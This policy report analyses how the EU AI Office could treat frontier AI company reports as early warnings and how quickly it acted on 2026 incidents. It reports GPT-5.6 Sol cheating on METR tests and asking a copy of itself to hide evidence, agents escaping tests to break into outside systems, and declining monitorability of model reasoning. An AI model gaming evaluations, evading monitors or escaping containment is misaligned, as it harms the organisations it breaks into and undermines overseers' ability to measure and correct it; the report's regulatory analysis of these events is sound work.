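A Model Report is a warning if it contains information that should change a decision and arrives while that decision is still open. Most of what the AI Office receives won't meet both conditions. If a company reports that its new model is slightly better at coding than the last one, as expected, the Office can file the report without further action.

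A report that arrives too late for one decision can still be useful for another. Suppose a company discloses on release day that its model can break into the control systems of water plants. The Office can no longer influence the release, but it could still demand stronger safeguards, order an evaluation or tell the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Fast progress isn't alarming in itself. If the Office expected an ability to triple within a year and planned for it, a report that it tripled gives the Office no new reason to act. A much smaller improvement could matter more if it lets a model complete the last step of an attack, where it used to fail. An analyst therefore needs to know what the Office expected and at what point it would act, as well as what the company found.

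### Six signals to look for

| Signal | Why it could be alarming | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster improvement than before | The next systemic risk tier may arrive earlier than planned | A better test set-up raised the score |
| A threshold crossed, or no longer ruled out | Stronger safeguards may be due now | The company is being cautious because it has little evidence |
| A saturated test, on which the best models score near the maximum | Nobody knows how much further the ability extends | The test was easy, and a harder one gives a clear answer |
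| A smaller safety margin | A minor improvement, or a new way round the safeguards, could make the risk unacceptable | The company measured the margin more accurately |
| A weaker monitoring method | Bad behaviour may go unnoticed, so good results count for less | Other methods still work |
| An earlier forecast of the next tier | The Office has less time to prepare | The company redefined the tier |

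Each signal has a harmless explanation that an analyst can't rule out using the headline result alone. Public documents from 2026 contain examples of most of these signals, but not of a revised forecast, which companies send to the Office in their Frameworks.

When a model saturates a test, the company may no longer be able to rule out that the model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests. If a model failed them, Anthropic could be confident that it lacked the skills to speed up AI research substantially. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model had passed the top human thresholds on all but two of these tasks. On one task, speeding up a piece of code, a 300-fold speedup counted as equal to 40 hours of human work, and Opus 5 reached 449-fold. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided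 evidence that the model fell short of the company's risk thresholds.

That doesn't prove that Opus 5 can automate AI research, because the tasks are narrow. But Anthropic has lost one of its reasons for believing that it can't. It now relies mainly on its own staff, who worked with the model and didn't find it close to replacing them. It also measures how much AI speeds up their work, but for competitive reasons it publishes only some of those measurements. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if AI caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, but someone has to judge how much of any speedup AI caused. The Office would find it harder to check that judgement than a test score, so it should ask to see the unpublished measurements.

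Reporting only an upper limit can hide a worsening trend. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 attempted to get round restrictions, such as those on network access, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gave the same upper limit for similar behaviour. Both statements could be true even if the rate had risen ninefold, from 0.001% to 0.009%. Among 100 million monitored outputs, that would be a rise from 1,000 cases to 9,000. An analyst would need the counts to tell whether the behaviour had become more common.

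### One model with three time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. It puts successive models on a single scale, so it could serve as an early warning. But when METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three very different answers.

The model often cheated by METR's definition, which covers exploiting bugs in the test and using forbidden methods. In one task, it made interim submissions with hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

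| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The method in each row is open to objection. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that row's interval is so wide.

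According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, or 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, changing the scoring rule shifts the result by as much as about 18 months of progress would. An analyst who compared a company's report under one rule with its next report under another could mistake the rule change for an alarming jump or a collapse in capability.

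METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to judge a model when the main test fails. But the long-term trend can't show whether progress has suddenly sped up, so the only evidence left on that question is OpenAI's own scores.

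A reader could be more confident about the model's behaviour. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, although it noted that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. A spreadsheet entry of only "11.3 hours" would have made the model look unremarkable and left out METR's most important finding.

Even that finding is hard to interpret. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had noticed and reported these faults. It would worry more if the next model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. The Office could therefore receive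 a Model Report with far fewer faults and be unable to tell whether the model had improved.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that would have let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In METR's test, the result depended on how cheating was treated. In another case, it depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and stores information the model needs later.

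ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's new model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

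| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the model scored almost as well with no reasoning effort as with the maximum. In the Standard harness, effort made a large difference, but the score didn't rise steadily with it, since low effort produced half the score of no effort. If a company reported only one score from this table, the Office could not infer the others.

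Experienced readers have misread these figures. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, while Sol's came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still an eightfold rise.

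OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the set-up can matter. Scores tripled when OpenAI retained GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensed its conversations, without changing the model. As a rough guide, tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so most of the rise to 99.9% probably came from the new model. An analyst can only make this kind of correction if the company has run an old model in the new set-up.

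The Office could use both of Astra's scores. The Standard harness score is better for comparing companies or successive models, because every model gets the same minimal help. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools could achieve, so it is more relevant to the harm the model could do now. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

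Neither score measures a danger directly. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work in a laboratory or on a company's network, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room for the test to show further improvement.

The number of moves is probably a better signal than either score. Before the test, ARC Prize had expected AI models to keep needing more moves than people, even when they solved a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. The Office would have to make similar predictions in advance to notice such surprises itself.

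### From "very low" to "low"

Some of the most important statements in a report are single words, such as Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. In 2026, that rating appeared to change more often than it actually did.

| Document | Rating | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, earlier summary | Low | The summary didn't match the detailed section |
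| Same card, corrected on 25 June | Very low | Anthropic corrected the summary |
| Claude Sonnet 5 card, 30 June | Very low | Higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 card, 24 July | Very low | Higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
| Risk Report, 14 August | Low | Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, 1 September | Low | Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after those incidents |

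The change in June was an editing error. The summary of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card mistakenly described the risk as low, and Anthropic (2026) later listed the correction in a log of changes. An analyst who compared only the summaries of successive cards could have been wrongly alarmed in early June and wrongly reassured at the end of the month.

The August change was real. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In the September card, Anthropic explained that these incidents, which involved its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, had made it less certain. A reader could infer that the company had lost some confidence in its earlier judgement, but not that Fable 5.1 had done badly in its own tests. Mythos 5.1, the more permissive version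 of Fable 5.1, did slightly worse than Opus 5 in an automated check for misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5.

A reader also could not tell how much the risk had risen, because neither summary gives a probability. If "very low" meant below 0.1% and "low" meant between 0.1% and 1%, the rating would change from "very low" to "low" whether the risk rose by about a fifth, from 0.09% to 0.11%, or ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%. The risk can also rise without changing the rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rated that model's risk as very low but higher than for its predecessors.

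According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction because its best tests had saturated. It disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, which it had noticed only later. The gap affected its assessment of help with known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, the margin of safety was smaller than Anthropic believed, so no report written then could have disclosed the shortfall.

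Axios led with a different disclosure from the same document. Anthropic has an internal model, "Model 2", that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that it doesn't plan to release. Someone who tracked only the models on the market would have underestimated how capable Anthropic's models had become. This may matter more for the Office's planning than the change from "very low" to "low".

Outside reviewers can disagree with a rating even when they see more than the public does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had access to some non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This doesn't mean the risk was high, but it is a good reason to read the argument behind a rating as well as the rating itself.

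The August change warranted questions from the Office. It could have asked which assumption had failed, whether Anthropic's other models shared the problem, and whether the assessment submitted with Opus 5 three weeks earlier still held. The change was too vague to justify stronger action, such as restricting a model.

### How much could change between two updates?

Under the Code, six months can pass between updates on a company's best model. The table below illustrates how much a steadily growing ability could change in that time. It compares three assumed doubling times for a model that starts with a time horizon of ten hours. The growth factor is 2 to the power of the time elapsed divided by the doubling time.

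| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Ten hours becomes | Growth in twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 18 hours | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 28 hours | 8 times |
| 89 days | 4.2 times | 42 hours | 17 times |

A six-month-old report is still a fair guide to what the company can do at the slowest rate, but at the fastest rate it describes a model with about a quarter of the current ability. The last column matters for forecasting the next risk tier because a company may go a year between full assessments of its Framework.

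A safety margin can also run out between reports. If a company is at half the threshold, it will reach it in four months at the middle rate, two months before the next update is due. The duty to update early helps only if the company notices the margin running out.

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it would be to tell the growth rates in the table apart. METR's standard method gave 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Six months of growth at the middle rate would raise 11.3 hours to 32, which is still inside that interval, so even a near-tripling could be measurement error. An analyst would need several models measured the same way before claiming that progress had sped up.

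Anthropic faced a similar problem with its own index, which combines many tests into one number per model. Opus 5 had the highest score so far, 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Mythos 5's score of 161.3 fell within that interval, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. Opus 5 was also the first model of its class above the long-term trend line. Anthropic didn't think this meant that progress had sped up again since Mythos Preview, but it called the evidence inconclusive and said it would keep watching. The Office could reasonably have done the same, as long as it decided what result from the next model would change its mind.

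A model's danger doesn't rise in proportion to its time horizon. If an attack takes an expert 30 hours, an increase from 5 hours to 10 may add little risk, while an increase from 20 to 40 could make the whole attack feasible.

### Why most alarms would be false

Few reports will contain a serious warning, so even good analysts will raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the Office receives 60 reports a year, three of them alarming, and that its analysts flag 80% of the alarming reports and 10% of the other 57. On average, they would flag about two alarming reports and six routine ones each year.

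On average they would raise 2.4 true alarms and 5.7 false ones a year, so about 30% of their alarms would be true. If they cut the false-alarm rate to 2% and still caught 80% of the alarming documents, they would raise only 1.1 false alarms a year, and about 68% of their alarms would be true.

| | 10% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms a year | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| False alarms a year | 5.7 | 1.1 |
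| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 68% |
| Alarming documents missed a year | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Time spent on false alarms, at 20 person-days each | 114 person-days | 23 person-days |

A 30% success rate would be acceptable if a flag only led to a phone call and a request for more data, but far too low if it led to a model's removal from the market. The Office should therefore accept many false alarms when it decides whom to question, but very few when it decides whom to restrict.

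A second check on flagged documents would help even if the first analysts were no better. If another team confirmed 90% of the true alarms and wrongly confirmed 20% of the false ones, about 65% of the remaining flags would be right, but the Office would catch 72% of the alarming documents instead of 80%. This assumes that the second team's mistakes are independent of the first's, for example because it tests the model instead of rereading the company's text.

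Missed warnings are harder to learn from. With an 80% detection rate, the Office would have a 0.8^3, or about 51%, chance of catching all three alarming documents in a year, so it would miss at least one in about half of all years. It might not find out until something went wrong, if ever. With so few cases a year, it would take many years to tell whether its analysts catch 80% of warnings or 50%.

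The Office could measure this sooner with practice cases. It could take old reports whose outcomes are known, add a warning to some of them, and see what its analysts find. These exercises would measure the rates assumed in the table, although staff may be more alert during an exercise than during a busy launch period.

### What would make the signals easier to read

The Office could ask every company to run the same small set of tests in a fixed set-up, and again in whatever set-up gets the model's best performance. When a company changes a test, it should run an older model on the new version too. Anthropic did something close to this with Opus 5. It kept the old results for comparison and added a harder version of a saturated task. On the harder version, Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold speedup and Mythos 5 an 8-fold one. But Anthropic recalculates its whole index when it adds new models, so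 old and new figures don't match exactly. The Office would need the full recalculated series with each report, or it might mistake a revised figure for a change in capability.

**Raw transcripts** show how a model got its score. In METR's tasks, an automatic grader would not have distinguished a solved problem from a stolen answer. Transcripts can also show that a model is weaker than its scores suggest. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several of Anthropic's automated biology tests. Anthropic then asked Mythos 5 and early versions of Opus 5 to plan a 24-hour campaign to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 and the other none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work.

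Anthropic used this result as evidence that Opus 5 was the less dangerous model for developing new biological weapons. That conclusion depends on three runs and on a fault that a skilled user might be able to fix with better instructions, so a biologist at the Office would want to read all three runs before accepting it.

Some patterns are visible only to someone who reads several companies' reports. In its September card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. That same week, OpenAI released Astra, whose reasoning had also become harder to monitor. Either result could be peculiar to one model, but together they suggest that monitoring models' reasoning, a safeguard used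 across the industry, may be becoming less effective. Two models are too few to be sure. The AI Office receives confidential reports from several providers, so it is better placed than almost anyone to notice such a pattern.

**Stated uncertainty.** METR gave intervals for two of its three figures and warned that none was robust, so a careful reader knows not to rely on them much. Companies could likewise give a probability range for ratings such as "low" and explain what would raise or lower the rating. The ranges would often be guesses, but the Office could compare a guess of 0.1% to 1% with the next one, which it can't do with a word like "low".

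A document's length is a poor guide to its importance. Anthropic's August Risk Report ran to 186 pages, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found almost all of it meaningfully new, though a hurried reader could easily mistake a document that long for a formality.

### Triggers agreed in advance

The Office could decide which findings would lead it to act before a report arrives, and tell companies what to expect. This would make it harder to explain away a bad result in the week of a popular launch, when the company is confident and the evidence is incomplete. It would also help the Office treat companies equally, because it would choose those findings before knowing which companies would report them.

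METR has worked in a similar way. When it evaluated GPT-5, it judged that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create a risk from automated research or from models copying themselves without permission. When it evaluated a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked whether that judgement still held. It found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), in line with the trend, and no critical change in the model's design, training incentives, or the tools and access it had. METR could therefore treat the new model as a low-risk step. A result far above the range it expected would have undermined the earlier judgement.

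The triggers below are illustrations of what the Office could adopt.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| Time horizon grows more than fourfold in six months, in the same set-up | Ask for transcripts and have a contractor repeat the test |
| A company drops a saturated test without a harder replacement | Ask what evidence now supports its conclusion |
| A company brings forward its forecast of the next risk tier by three months or more | Meet the company and revise the Office's own plans |
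| A company's monitors catch fewer deliberately planted faults than before | Ask which other safeguards depend on those monitors |
| An external evaluator can't obtain a robust result | Speak to the evaluator and consider an evaluation by the Office |

Each trigger has to be set relative to the expected trend. If time horizons double every four months, a trigger set at twofold growth would go off with every six-monthly update, and staff would soon ignore it. A fourfold trigger would not go off at that rate, but it would if the doubling time fell to 89 days. Measurement error could also set it off, so the first response should be to repeat the test.

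Fixed thresholds can encourage box-ticking. A company could aim to stay just below a threshold, and an official could approve a worrying report because no threshold had been crossed. Fixed thresholds also exaggerate small differences. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, a score above 0.80 counts as notable, and Opus 5 scored 0.802. A score of 0.798 would have indicated almost the same capability, but an official applying the threshold mechanically would have treated it differently.

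Fixed triggers can also miss new risks. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards, and that such standards may be the wrong goal when the technology changes so fast. GPT-5.6 Sol supports this concern because it cheated so often that nobody could measure its capabilities, and a list of triggers based only on capability scores would not have covered that.

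These objections are strong against triggers used to decide whether a model is safe. They are weaker against triggers that only require the Office to ask a question, because staff could still investigate anything else that worried them. A company that stayed just below one threshold would still have to explain its transcripts, forecasts and monitoring. The Office's private tests would also make it harder for companies to aim just below a threshold.

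The Office would still have to set aside time for open-ended reading. It could ask each reviewer to name the most surprising thing in a report, even if no trigger has gone off, and have a colleague from another specialism look at it. It should also revise the list of triggers whenever a test saturates or an incident reveals a risk that no trigger covered, which would have meant several revisions in 2026.

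## How quickly did the Office learn and act in 2026?

Two episodes in 2026 can be dated well enough to measure how fast the AI Office learned of a problem and responded. In the spring, the Commission was in talks with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose cyber abilities had caused alarm. From July, several companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped their tests and got into other organisations' computers. The Commission's binding powers began on 2 August, months into the first episode and about two weeks into the second.

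### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and gave it to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder reported that by May, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only authority that had been able to test the model directly.

On 6 May a committee of the European Parliament debated the cyber risks of such models, and Anthropic declined to take part, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told the committee that the Commission could request information and access to models from 2 August, 88 days later.

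The same month, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos. He would not speculate on whether the meetings would lead to access. OpenAI, by contrast, had approached the Commission and offered access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. When a journalist asked Regnier whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, he avoided the question. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic turned down a request or the Commission never made one.

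The Commission wasn't quite ready for OpenAI's offer either. Regnier said it had not yet decided who would use the access. He named ENISA, the AI Office, and DG Connect, the Commission department that includes the Office.

In June, Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. According to Clubic, ENISA did not receive a model from that family until mid to late September, when it got a successor, Mythos 5.

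The table counts from the debate of 6 May, because the model was already causing concern by then. The true delays are longer.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | MEPs debate Mythos without Anthropic | 0 |
| May | Commission reports several meetings with Anthropic but no access; OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 Cyber | 25 at most |
| June | Report that Anthropic has offered ENISA access | 26 to 55 |
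| 2 August | Commission can demand access | 88 |
| Mid to late September | ENISA receives Mythos 5 | About 130 to 147 |

ENISA still had to wait roughly six to eight weeks after the Commission could have demanded access. US export controls were part of the reason. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says it took the EU months to test Mythos "following US export control orders". An EU official told AFP anonymously that the problem could arise again. If American law forbids a company to share a model abroad, a European fine won't necessarily get the EU access to it.

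In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel to monitor models until its own powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the Panel until 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). There was therefore no Panel for the first 303 of the 365 days before those powers began, and the Mythos affair began during that time.

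*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* calls the Commission's response to cyber threats from advanced AI "immediate", citing its work with member states, AI providers, industry and international partners. "Immediate" fairly describes the meetings, but the EU took months longer to get a model it could test.

### When the Office heard about the agent incidents

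In July, agents running on OpenAI's models left their testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported on 18 September that a Gemini model had done much the same to three companies.

OpenAI's August technical report dates the Hugging Face attack to 11 to 13 July, while Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* puts its start at 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test.

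On 31 July Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In OpenAI's case this can only mean its role in the attack, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack itself. OpenAI's role was public by 30 July, so the Office probably heard within ten days of 20 July. Euractiv reported that OpenAI made this notification under the AI Act. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met that deadline because the date of the notice isn't public.

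Anthropic took longer to find its own incidents. It reviewed more than 140,000 test runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and found three cases. Foo (2026) reported that the company announced them on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty tests dated back to April. If the earliest break-in happened that month, at least 91 days passed before the public heard about it. The Office could hardly have learned of it much sooner, because Anthropic hadn't noticed it.

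The Office drew criticism for being slow to react publicly. On 30 July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response to the first incident had been "silence". The officials told reporters the next day that they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally.

The table measures time from three starting points: the day OpenAI traced the attack, the day Anthropic disclosed its cases, and the day the Commission's powers began.

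| Official action | Date in 2026 | Days after 20 July | Days after 30 July | Days after 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials comment on the incidents | 31 July | 11 | 1 | Before the powers |
| First formal requests for information | 24 to 26 August | 35 to 37 | 25 to 27 | 22 to 24 |
| Special meeting of the Scientific Panel | 9 October | 81 | 71 | 68 |
| Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | 6 November | 109 | 99 | 96 |
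| Formal proceedings | None by 4 December | More than 137 | More than 127 | More than 124 |

The Office asked its first formal questions quickly, in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday. The 99-day gap before its detailed questions about the incidents is harder to defend. During that time Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI released Astra, so both companies had newer models in use while the Office was still trying to establish what had happened in the summer's tests.

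### The requests of late August

The Commission must have sent its first information requests by 26 August. That afternoon, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had already contacted more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, which it may have taken from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that Boursorama places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

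Accounts also differ on which companies the figure "more than 30" covers. Mondaq applies it only to companies that the Office asked about copyright and training data, while Borak and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) apply it to all companies that received requests. On 9 October, Virkkunen said in an interview reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright. These add up to about 30, so "more than 30" is most likely the total.

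The smaller figure matters more for the Office's workload on frontier risk. The middle case of the workload estimate above also uses ten providers.

The Commission was slow to name the ten recipients. In the same round of interviews, Virkkunen told dpa (2026) that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports her saying that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

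The Office's safety questions covered security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of, testing by external evaluators, and how companies monitor models already on the market. The Office also sent guidance on how to do an external evaluation. The questions were sensible after the summer's incidents, and the security questions directly addressed what had gone wrong.

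They also overlap with what a Model Report must contain. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so their reports should already have covered security, safeguards and external evaluation. The Office could have innocent reasons to ask again, since some recipients may not have signed, older models have until August 2027 to comply, and a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a formal request. But the Office may also have found the reports not detailed enough. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first claimed that the two companies' voluntary documents had proved insufficient. Constantin repeated the claim but noted that The Next Web had not verified it independently. Nobody has said whether those documents included Model Reports.

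It is also unclear how much pressure the requests put on companies. The Commission can send a simple request or adopt a formal decision, and Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission hasn't said which it used for OpenAI and Anthropic. The news agency dpa describes the requests as binding.

### The Panel's meeting and a second round of questions

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. The agenda also included how well people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The European Commission's website lists these topics but gives no conclusions. The Commission had appointed the Panel 130 days earlier, and the Panel had first met by the end of July (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). None of the public accounts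 mentions a qualified alert.

On 9 November, Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the Office was still analysing the replies. This was the fullest account so far of what the Office knew. The Office had sent the questions at least 75 days earlier, but the companies may have taken much of that time to answer, and their deadline isn't public.

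She also said that the Office had sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- which of them had happened in Europe, and of what kind
- which models had caused them
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards

These are basic questions to be asking more than three months after the companies first briefed the Commission. Virkkunen explained that the Office had received incident reports but had no overall picture. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

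Virkkunen's account and that of the officials who said in July that the companies had told them first can still both be true if reporting worked for the best-known cases and failed for some of the others. The officials were referring to two disclosures by two companies, while Virkkunen was describing several months and said that other companies had had incidents too.

The date of the specific questions is also in doubt. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission had contacted both companies about the breaches in October. On 14 October, Euronews had already linked requests for information to the breaches. The Commission may have sent questions in October that Virkkunen didn't mention, or the unnamed sources may have been wrong by a few days. Her date is better because she gave it on the record three days after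 the event. If the sources are right, the gap after 2 August falls from 96 days to between 60 and 90.

Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

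Any such proceedings would face a dispute over whether the AI Act applies. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, say that this leaves Europeans "unprotected". Legal experts also doubt that the Act covers the summer's incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's summary of the Euronews report.

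The Commission disagrees. Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law against any provider, "starting from the testing phase", if the provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. He said such cases include cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse.

The Commission could make at least three arguments. One is that the duty to reduce risks in Article 55 extends to a model's development. Bloomberg's sources seem to have this in mind when they say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company could reply that the duty applies only once a model is on the market, even though it then also covers how the model was developed. On that reading, the Act would not cover a model that was never released, however badly a test went.

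Another argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking a live company is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, and nobody intended these agents to be there. A court might not accept that an accident turned a laboratory test into a real-world one.

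The Commission's simplest argument would apply to models already on sale, because companies keep testing models after release and the exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. If one of the models involved was available to European customers at the time, the Commission would not need to win the argument about development.

This may explain two of the questions of 6 November. The answer to "which models?" would show whether any was already on the market, and the answer to "what happened in Europe?" would show whether Regnier's condition is met. The Office needs both answers before it can defend a case in court, even though the questions look elementary.

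But on Regnier's reading, the Commission couldn't act if an agent escaped from a test in California and damaged only an American company, with no effect on the EU's market. The same fault could still let the next agent into a hospital in Lyon. Whether the Act covered an escape would depend on where the agent happened to go, but a regulator that wants early warning also needs to hear about escapes that don't affect Europe. The Code partly fills this gap for its signatories, who have promised to track serious incidents at every stage of a model's life.

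Most of this dispute does not affect the August questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have other models on the European market, and the Office can ask how they secure, test and monitor those models without proving anything about an experiment in July.

### Why wasn't the Office faster?

The Office was plausibly delayed because it lacked information, powers, skill or political backing. The evidence is much better for a lack of information and powers than for the other two causes.

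Missing information is the best-supported explanation for the Office's delay over the agent incidents, because Virkkunen said so and the chronology fits. Anthropic found its cases only by searching old records, and OpenAI needed a week or more to connect its test to an attack that had already happened. A larger Office would not have eliminated that part of the delay. The Office could have shortened the next part by asking in August how many incidents there had been, since the companies' July briefings had already given it reason to ask.

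**Missing powers** mattered in the Mythos case, but they can't be the whole explanation. Until August the Commission could only ask, and its only leverage over Anthropic was what it might do later. The UK institute had no legal power to compel Anthropic either, yet it tested the model. It had an established testing team and a record of working with developers, which gave companies more reason to cooperate. OpenAI's offer shows that the Commission could also get access without powers if a company was willing.

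After 2 August the Office had the powers it had been waiting for, at least for models on the market. It still obtained Mythos 5 by agreement and didn't publicly open an evaluation under Article 92. Doubts about the testing exemption may have made it more careful with the incidents, but they don't explain why it didn't ask for a count until the autumn.

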